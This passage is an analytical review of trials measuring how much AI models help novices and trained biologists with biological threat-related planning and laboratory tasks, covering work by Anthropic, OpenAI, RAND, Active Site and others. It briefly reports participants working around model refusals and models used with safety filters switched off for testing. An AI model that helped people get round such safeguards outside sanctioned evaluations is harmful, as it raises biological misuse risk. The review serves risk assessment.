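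Opus 4's ratio of 2.5 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the groups were very small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6, so the trial could not rule out a ratio above 2.8. Anthropic was right not to treat it as proof of safety. The decision also rested on other evidence, including an assessment by biosecurity specialists at Deloitte that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process.

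The thresholds are harder to defend. Ho and Berg point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if the highest score is 100%. Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric, so outsiders cannot check what a score of 63% represents. When Deloitte updated the rubric, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. Ho and Berg still think the stricter protections were largely justified, since the available tests could not rule out a serious risk.

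Few other companies had anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared seven AI developers. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of that comparison, lists only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial. Meta had run one for its earlier Llama 3 model, according to Ho and Berg.

In a trial run by the AI Security Institute, novices wrote laboratory protocols in virology. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is good evidence of a gain, but the number of additional successes depends on the success rate of the internet-only group, which the institute's report does not give. The odds ratio would imply a success rate of about 34% with AI if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, and about 82% if half had.

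The Amazon-led trial by Gupta and colleagues was much larger than Anthropic's but found a material gain only for radiological plans, so a gain in one kind of planning may not carry over to another. The trial does not show that Anthropic's result was due to chance, because the two companies tested different models and graded the plans differently.

According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its 2026 models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. Its main concern with such models is now whether they can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Once a company assumes that its models help novices, another novice trial is less likely to change its safeguards, so the public evidence on novices could easily become outdated as models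 improve.

### What a written score can show

A written trial can show whether AI helps a novice find relevant knowledge, apply it to a problem and put together a more complete plan. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than LAB-Bench because it covers practical troubleshooting, including some tacit knowledge. One part of LAB-Bench asks people to find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, but someone trying to cause harm could look up the correct version.

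Because a rubric adds up points, a plan can score well and still contain one serious mistake that would ruin a real project. If a project had ten essential steps and a 63% chance of success at each, it would succeed only about 1% of the time. A rubric score of 63% is not the same as a 63% chance of success at each step, but the example shows how a plan with a good average score can still be almost certain to fail. The critical errors in Anthropic's trials therefore matter at least as much as the scores.

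Tests also have an answer key, which someone acting alone would lack. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 creative biology questions about harmless organisms, the model averaged 0.45 out of 1, but scored 0.81 when only the best of its 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic used the average because a malicious user could not tell which answers were correct.

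Written tests don't measure manual skill, access to equipment and materials, or persistence after repeated failures. Ho and Berg argue that poor results on such tests are reassuring but good results are ambiguous. A poor result from novices using a model is reassuring only if the model alone also does badly, since novices may otherwise improve just by relying on it more. A good result is weak evidence of how novices would do in a laboratory, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a gap between how well models do on such tests and how useful they are to novices in practice.

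## Written biology trials with students and trained scientists

AI helps trained scientists write better biological plans and protocols, at least with recent models. It is much less clear whether AI helps them more than it helps beginners, because trials of scientists seldom include a less trained group working on the same task. A 2024 trial came closest to a fair comparison, but it gave its two groups different versions of the model.

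### Two studies from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. An accurate answer included every key step, and a complete one included the details needed to carry those steps out.

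| | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. A test of total accuracy alone, without that correction, would have been significant.

The experts gained 2 to 3.5 times as much as the students, which may reflect amplification or a difference between the models the two groups used. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the refusals. Familiarity with AI could have favored the students, since around half of them used language models every day and very few experts did, but OpenAI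 found no link between that experience and accuracy.

The difference between the experts' gain and the students' would be uncertain even if everyone had used the same model. Suppose participants' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an invented but plausible figure. The experts' gain in accuracy would then be about twice its standard error, but the 0.63-point difference between the two groups' gains would be only about equal to its standard error, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

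The grading may also have favoured experts. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, so good advice about a later step earned points only for people who had got the earlier ones right. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did reach the level of experts without it. OpenAI drew no strong conclusions about students because its students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

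In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested teams instead of individuals, using two language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve three-person teams planned fictional attacks over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. Each team was meant to include a strategist, at least one person with biology experience and one with language model experience. In each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model.

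Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 to 9. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which penalises a plan that is weak on either. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, so its overall score was 2.37 rather than the 2.88 an ordinary average would have given.

Plans written with AI averaged 3.30, and plans written with the internet alone averaged 3.52 (p = 0.64). Calculated from the published team scores, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about minus 1.2 to plus 0.8 points, so the study could not rule out a gain of more than a fifth over the internet-only average. No plan in either group came close to being workable.

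Refusals affected this study too. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other refused less often, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. A team that reported getting the information it needed from this second model wrote the lowest-scoring plan of the twelve.

Each team's members had different skills, so readers cannot tell from its score which member gained from the AI. Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams, all with AI. Two had little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest of all 15. The third team knew language models very well but lacked biology experience, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest.

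The chat logs showed that the winning team owed its result mostly to careful reading of published papers and hardly at all to the model, so that contrast doesn't show that skill with AI matters more than knowledge of biology. The graders also didn't discuss the winning plan as a group, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. None of the three teams had a counterpart without AI, so their scores don't measure uplift.

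Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies had too many limitations to be conclusive and were more useful as a guide to designing better studies. The models they tested are also now several generations old.

### Biologists writing a virology protocol

Anthropic has since run a more demanding trial with several of its models. PhD-level biologists, none of them experts in biological weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric and checked them for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

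Anthropic published the first results in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the capabilities and safety report released with the model. Ten people with Opus 4.5 scored about 1.97 times as high as 11 people with only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model was more helpful than its predecessors and led to fewer critical errors, but that the remaining errors still made the protocols unworkable.

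Anthropic repeated the exercise in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, using a new control group of six. It also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own, as an agent with additional tools.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
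| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview earned about 0.64 of the available marks, compared with about 0.37 for the control group. The gain, a ratio of 1.7, was statistically significant, so this trial is much better evidence that AI helps trained scientists than either of the 2024 studies. The ratio was higher for Opus 4.5, at 1.97, even though the Mythos Preview protocols had fewer critical failures. This may be because the two trials had different control groups. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which might help explain why they made fewer critical errors than those using the newer Opus 4.6.

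None of the protocols would have worked. The best one written with Mythos Preview contained two critical failures, and all but two of the participants' protocols contained at least four. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol would be notable.

A better but still faulty protocol benefits people who can repair it. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of finding and fixing each critical failure, and a novice has a 20% chance. The table shows their chances of repairing a whole protocol if each repair is independent.

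| Critical failures in the protocol | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 41% |
| 2 | 4% | 64% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In this invented example, going from four failures to two adds 23 percentage points to the expert's chance of success and 4 to the novice's, although the novice's chance rises 25-fold. Removing the last two adds 36 points for the expert and 96 for the novice. A model that gradually makes fewer errors would therefore widen the gap between expert and novice for most of its improvement, then close it abruptly at the end. The example covers only the written protocol. Anthropic stresses that even experts would find a perfect protocol hard to carry out.

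Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols alone. All five scored at or above the middle of the range for biologists using the same model, and they had slightly fewer critical failures on average. The biologists' training thus seems to have added little to what the model could do with a good set of tools. A novice who submitted one of those protocols unchanged would have matched a typical biologist with AI, closing the gap between them on the written task. However, no novices took part, and five runs are too few to settle whether biologists add anything.

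### Specialists, generalists and a crop disease

Anthropic's stricter threshold for biological risk concerns whether a model can substitute for the world's few leading specialists. Testing this on weapons would be hazardous, so Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on a defensive problem. Six biologists with doctorates each had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, working with Mythos 5 and a partner who was expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists. The other three specialized in plant disease, and two of them were world-leading experts on the disease or on resistance to it.

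Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be able to replace specialist expertise, and took it to suggest that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places among the six teams one time in five by chance. The ranking is therefore no evidence that generalists do better than specialists with AI, and only modest evidence that specialists have no large advantage.

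Anthropic and Frontier Design Group ran the exercise again for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialists and three generalists, and this time the specialists did slightly better. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise but that specialists were still modestly better at spotting technical details. For example, specialists noticed that several of the proposed forms of resistance conflicted, which the model had not pointed out.

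Together, the two exercises make it fairly plausible that specialists and generalists write plans of similar quality when they have a strong model and expert help in using it. They cannot show that AI closed a gap, because no team worked without AI. A 2-point lead for specialists with the model could mean that AI removed most of a 20-point lead, or that specialists would have led by only 2 points without it.

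A comparison group without AI might not have settled this either if it had the same 16 hours. Graders of the first exercise estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, and seven of the nine people asked in the second exercise thought the task impossible without the model. Specialists and generalists might both have produced very little in 16 hours, which would have made the gap between them look small. A fair test would give the teams without AI several weeks.

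The generalists were also far from novices, since their doctorates in microbiology let them read the relevant papers and judge whether a proposal made sense. Their results bear on whether a scientist from a nearby field can replace a specialist, which would matter to a well-funded group that could hire biologists but not the few leading people in a subject. The results are weak evidence about people who have never studied biology. Because every team had an expert in using language models, the exercises also did not test the effect of differences in prompting skill, which could favour either group.

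### Who gets more out of the same model

Anthropic also asks specialists to try to misuse its models and then rate how much help they got. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could provide. More than a dozen specialists rated Mythos Preview. None gave it a 4, and the median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

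Several of these specialists independently said that the model helped most where the user knew least. This suggests that it narrows the gap between novices and experts, but one of them warned that people may simply fail to notice a model's errors outside their own field. Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, in which people who knew more and were better at questioning the model got more capable help. A small trial with ten chemists, seven of whom used the model, also found a significant gain over the internet alone for people with doctorates but no weapons expertise.

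Both observations could be right. A model can give the most new information to the person who knows least, while the person who knows most is better able to turn its answers into a sound plan. The tests of Mythos 5.1 support this reading. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while other users carried the mistakes forward. The model rarely invented references, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, and catching that error requires familiarity with the subject. It also gave overoptimistic plans. It readily corrected them when someone objected, but that helps little if the user doesn't see a problem.

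Ten biologists with doctorates each spent up to 16 hours using Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. None wrote a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, but specialists who worked with the same model consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic sees this as evidence that the model is a "powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities".

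The evidence for that view is weaker than it looks because neither exercise had a group without AI. Anthropic notes that experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm without AI. The specialists might have written feasible plans on their own, in which case the comparison shows the advantage of their existing expertise rather than the model's help. Saving specialists time could still be dangerous, but a feasibility score would not measure the time saved.

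In a later trial, five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, planned similar scenarios with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Combining their skills evidently did not make up for the model's weaknesses, though this trial also had no comparison teams working without the model.

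### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 could not replace leading specialists. It cited the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment and tendency to make errors that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to the model's more advanced biological abilities, as it had for Mythos 5.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but criticised the basis for the decision. Most of the case rested on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Of the three in chemistry, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it 0. With ratings that far apart, one more expert could change the overall result, so the reviewers' call for larger panels seems right. They also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment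 of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although outside groups had examined other risks.

Another criticism concerned a computer-based test in which people or models analyse data on genetic sequences and then design new ones. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Based on wages and the price of running the model, the reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources, so the test may understate what the model can do. If so, the expertise needed for this kind of design work could be falling faster than the ratings suggest, since the model worked with little human guidance. But the test ends with a design on a computer, and the user still has to choose a worthwhile goal.

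### The missing comparison

The table shows which of the main trials had the four groups needed to tell levelling from amplification.

| Trial | Less trained, without AI | Less trained, with AI | More trained, without AI | More trained, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 25 students | 25 students | 25 experts | 25 experts, with a less restricted model |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | None | 3 teams | 4 mixed teams | 8 mixed teams |
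| Opus 4.5 protocol | None | None | 11 biologists | 10 biologists |
| Mythos Preview protocol | None | None | 6 biologists | 12 biologists |
| Mythos 5 crop disease | None | 3 generalist teams | None | 3 specialist teams |
| Mythos 5.1 crop disease | None | 3 generalist teams | None | 2 specialist teams |

Only OpenAI's trial tested both experts and less trained people with and without AI, and its less trained participants had studied biology. Zhang and colleagues' study of novices included all of these groups except experts with AI.

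Comparing results across trials does not show whether novices or experts gain more from AI assistance, because the tasks, rubrics and models differed. In Anthropic's planning trial, participants described as novices scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, while biologists writing a virology protocol scored about 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The biologists' smaller relative gain may simply reflect a task on which scores were harder to improve.

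The full comparison would require many participants. Suppose protocol scores range from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and AI raises experts' scores by 0.27 and novices' by 0.17. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.10 difference between those gains, a trial would need about 70 people in each of the four groups, or about 280 in total. The Mythos Preview trial had 18 people in its main comparison.

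Safety concerns, as well as cost, make larger trials difficult. OpenAI limited its study to 100 people partly because every participant learns something about creating biological threats. It also ran criminal background checks and supervised the experts in person at a secure site. A larger trial would expose more people to the same material, including novices who would otherwise never have encountered it. Defensive problems such as the crop disease avoid much of this difficulty, so researchers could give them to hundreds of people with very different levels of training. The results would apply to weapons work only as far as the two kinds of task require the same skills, but they could at least show whether the gap between novices and specialists shrinks when both have AI.

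## Trials at the laboratory bench

AI assistance has produced large gains on written biology tests, but not yet at the laboratory bench. In the biggest trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to complete a demanding series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, although AI probably helped them a little with individual tasks. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the result to novices' lack of hands-on skill. Others re-examined the trial's records and found that many participants had gone wrong before the hands-on work began, and that the models had often given them bad advice.

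### Eight weeks without an instructor

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from a biological science, so many already knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

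Everyone received four hours of general training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with safety filters switched off. The other group worked on devices that blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. Only four of its members reported using AI occasionally.

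The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, which stood in for the laboratory work of building a virus from its genetic code. Active Site used unrelated, low-risk materials for each task so nobody could end up with anything dangerous.

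Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. In these respects the trial was harder than a university practical. Some things were still easier than in a real project, since Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work. Participants could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

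### Few finished, with or without AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (P = 0.759).

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
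| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The risk ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The difference in percentage points is more informative. Its rough 95% interval runs from minus 10 to plus 7, which excludes the gain of about 22 points that Active Site assumed when it planned the trial. Mid-2025 models clearly did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, but they could have doubled a very small number of successes without the trial detecting it.

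Active Site had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher (a ratio of 1.25), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

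Those p-values slightly overstate the evidence. They come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI, and an ordinary two-sided test would double the second to about 0.05. Active Site also did not correct for testing several tasks. Still, a modest benefit in cell culture seems likely, because participants with AI both progressed faster and made fewer attempts.

Because there were so few successes, the researchers afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model uses the results for each task to help estimate the others, and it accounts for differences in ability between participants. It estimated the effect of AI on a typical task of this kind as a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% chance of containing the true value, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

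The same model produced a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because its estimate also drew on the better results from the separate tasks. Combining the tasks this way is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all of them, but the cloning result gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers added this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

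The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The count of 21 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because more of the AI group started each task and that early lead carries over into the later steps. On a cruder measure, a single milestone the researchers had set in advance for each task, the AI group did slightly worse in virus production and better in every other task.

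### Differences among the novices

The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at cloning and virus production were unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both, but at least 5.2% and 6.6% did. A small minority of novices could evidently do all the core work in eight weeks with the internet and no instructor, and AI did not noticeably increase their share.

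Active Site tested whether some kinds of novices gained more from AI than others, but could do this only for cell culture because so few people succeeded at the later tasks. Neither previous biology experience (P = 0.27) nor previous experience with language models (P = 0.12) detectably changed the effect of AI. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning did better at cell culture. This link was about equally strong in both groups, though statistically significant only in the internet group, so AI does not seem to have made up for the difference in ability.

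These checks provide almost no evidence about experts, because the sample had none. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84% of participants scored 10 or less, so the comparison was mostly between complete beginners and people with slightly more experience.

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the other group grew more convinced that it would have helped.

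### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core sequence. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives each group's median forecasts, and the last column divides one median by the other, which is only a rough guide to the effect the group expected.

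| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Almost everyone overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, mainly because they thought far too many novices would succeed without AI. But their forecasts imply that AI has a fairly small effect, which is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. People who do this work every day may have forgotten how hard it is to start, but this is only a guess, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

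Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. So they regarded novices' skill at the bench as relevant to the risk, but thought a fivefold gain in that skill would only roughly double the risk from their initial estimate of 0.3%.

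The respondents predicted that if the trial were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the respondents had just seen AI do worse than they expected and did not yet know how many of the failures began with a mistake in the design.

### Los Alamos and the AI Security Institute

The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos produced a more encouraging result for AI, on an easier task. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked staff to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. They supplied everything needed and allowed two attempts. All ten people had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

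On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. On the most important outcome, a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people in the AI group and two in the other. In groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt, the widest of the three, about half the time.

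Participants who were stuck could also get help from an expert, which Active Site did not allow. That help probably raised success in both groups and makes the second attempt hard to interpret. The pilot is more useful for its observations of people at work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. This confused the volunteers, though a person who knew the equipment would have ignored the instruction at once. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

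The AI Security Institute reports more positive results from its internal studies. It says novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and describes no control group, so its finding is compatible with a large effect of AI or with none. Some of Active Site's participants also succeeded at hard tasks with AI, but about as many did so without it.

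The link between more interaction and more success is also hard to interpret, because people who persist with an experiment have more occasions to consult the model and more chances to succeed, even if its advice is useless. In Active Site's trial, the corresponding link was positive but far from statistically significant. The two findings are compatible, but only a randomised comparison could show that using the model more causes more success.

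The institute's stronger evidence concerns written work. It ran the trial in which novices wrote virology protocols, and it confirmed in a real laboratory that selected protocols written by models could work. Models also scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about fixing failed experiments, and from mid-2025 they beat experts on questions that included photographs like those a novice might take. But a person who wants help with an experiment has to notice that it failed and describe how, and about 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image.

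### How many failures began with a bad design

Active Site's researchers had already seen that the models did poorly at cloning. Before starting the lab work for that task, participants had to design the construct on a computer, choosing suitable pieces of DNA and a way to join them. The models often got this design step wrong, although it requires no manual work and so should have been where they helped most.

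The original paper nevertheless made the design step look like a minor obstacle. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, it counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 made the correct products, which suggested that the other 44 had failed at the bench work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that this count was misleading. Many of the 56 had requested several possible pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The analysts therefore read the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had started the hands-on step with a design that could work.

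The 65 people in the AI group who failed at cloning therefore divide into 17 who never requested materials, 31 who used an unworkable design and 17 who had a workable design but still did not get the right products. Almost twice as many people failed with an unworkable design as with a workable one. Practice at the bench cannot make an unworkable design succeed, so the trial's low success rate in cloning is much weaker evidence that manual skill is a barrier than it first appeared.

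Of the 29 people with a workable design, 12 (41%) succeeded. This is an upper estimate of how often novices would succeed at the hands-on step if they all had a good design. The people who got the design right were probably more careful or more able than the other 31, who might have succeeded less often even with the same design. If none of those 31 would have succeeded with it, the rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%.

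Better advice could therefore have greatly improved the success rate at cloning, though most people would still have failed. At a success rate of 41%, about 25 of the 60 people would have succeeded instead of 12, doubling the AI group's overall rate from 16% to about 32%. A third of those who succeeded at cloning also completed the rest of the core sequence. If that share had stayed the same, about 11% of the AI group would have completed the whole sequence, still well below the forecasters' 27%.

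The new count also has a weakness, because it depends on each person's last attempt. Someone who began with a good design, failed at the bench and then switched to a bad one counts as a design failure. The count also doesn't establish that the model caused each bad design, since a participant could have misread good advice or left something important out of a question. Transcripts do show that the models often gave wrong advice. The AI Security Institute found much the same when it tested models on their own in 2025. They could retrieve the genetic sequences needed for a similar kind of design but struggled to assemble a complete one.

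The models' bad advice is a better explanation for why AI did not help with cloning than for why the task was hard. Only 18% of the internet group succeeded, even though the models' mistakes did not affect them. They had to solve the same design problem themselves, and by the original paper's count they requested the right materials about as often as the AI group. The models seem to have been about as unreliable as a novice's own internet search.

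Newer models give much better advice on this step. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and they handle poorly written questions far better. Better handling of poor questions may matter just as much for novices, who often don't know which details an expert would include. A repeat of the trial would probably show a larger gain in cloning, but how much larger depends on the hands-on step, which no one has tested with the newer models.

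The reanalysis also bears on whether AI narrows or widens the gap between novices and experts. A trained molecular biologist could probably have spotted an unworkable design on the screen and asked the model to try again, while a novice might find out only after days of work at the bench. As models make fewer such mistakes, experts' advantage in checking designs should shrink, leaving mainly the difference in bench skill.

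### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How long that difference would last depends on tacit knowledge. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is more often a lack of skill than a lack of knowledge, and that people typically acquire the tacit part of that skill only through years of practice. Scholars who regard tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier to biological weapons point to the unwritten techniques that specialised procedures require. Teams hold some of this knowledge collectively, so a person working alone might never encounter it. On this view, AI could close the gap between novices and experts on written tasks but leave most of it in laboratory work.

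*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists, replies that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates how long a novice would need to learn each kind.

| Skill | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
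| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgment, at the bottom of the table, is a barrier for novices. But they argue that someone trying to cause harm may not need it, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. They add that training material for those skills is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

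Their evidence is mostly counts of people. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems, and amateurs have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills. But most of them had teachers and colleagues who could correct them on the spot, so the evidence supports the estimate of days with supervision better than the estimate of weeks without it.

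Active Site's trial tests the unsupervised case more directly, and its results on basic techniques favour Jia and colleagues. Without AI or an instructor, 78% of the internet group learned to measure liquids accurately and 55% succeeded at cell culture. The researchers had expected cell culture to be much harder for beginners, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor.

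Success rates in the same group were only 12% for virus production and 7% for RNA measurement, which seems to better support the other side. Limited time partly explains these rates. Participants could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, and the RNA task did not open until the 23rd of the 39 sessions. The results are also consistent with the table above, which allows months for learning to carry out a whole procedure. An eight-week trial cannot show whether the barrier lasts months or years, and a determined person might well be willing to spend months.

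Both sides could accept all these results and still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about which skills a harmful project needs. Jia and colleagues base their claim that foundational skills are enough on about 60 years of combined experience, and no bench trial has tested it. Active Site's core tasks resemble part of such a project, but participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks together. Unexpected problems would be likely to arise in those steps, so judgment might matter more there.

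If basic skills are as easy to learn as Jia and colleagues believe, AI may do little to help people learn them. People already learn a good deal from practice and videos, which fits the participants' preference for YouTube. Both groups in the trial could watch the same videos, so what they learned from them does not count as uplift. AI could help more with judgments that experts could write down but seldom do, such as what to try when cells look unhealthy. Jia and colleagues call this "weak" tacit knowledge, as distinct from muscle memory. The institute's troubleshooting questions measure this kind of knowledge, and models already beat experts on them.

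### Experts and newer models

No published bench trial seems to have compared experts with and without AI, or tested novices using 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Active Site has said its method could extend to people such as doctoral students.

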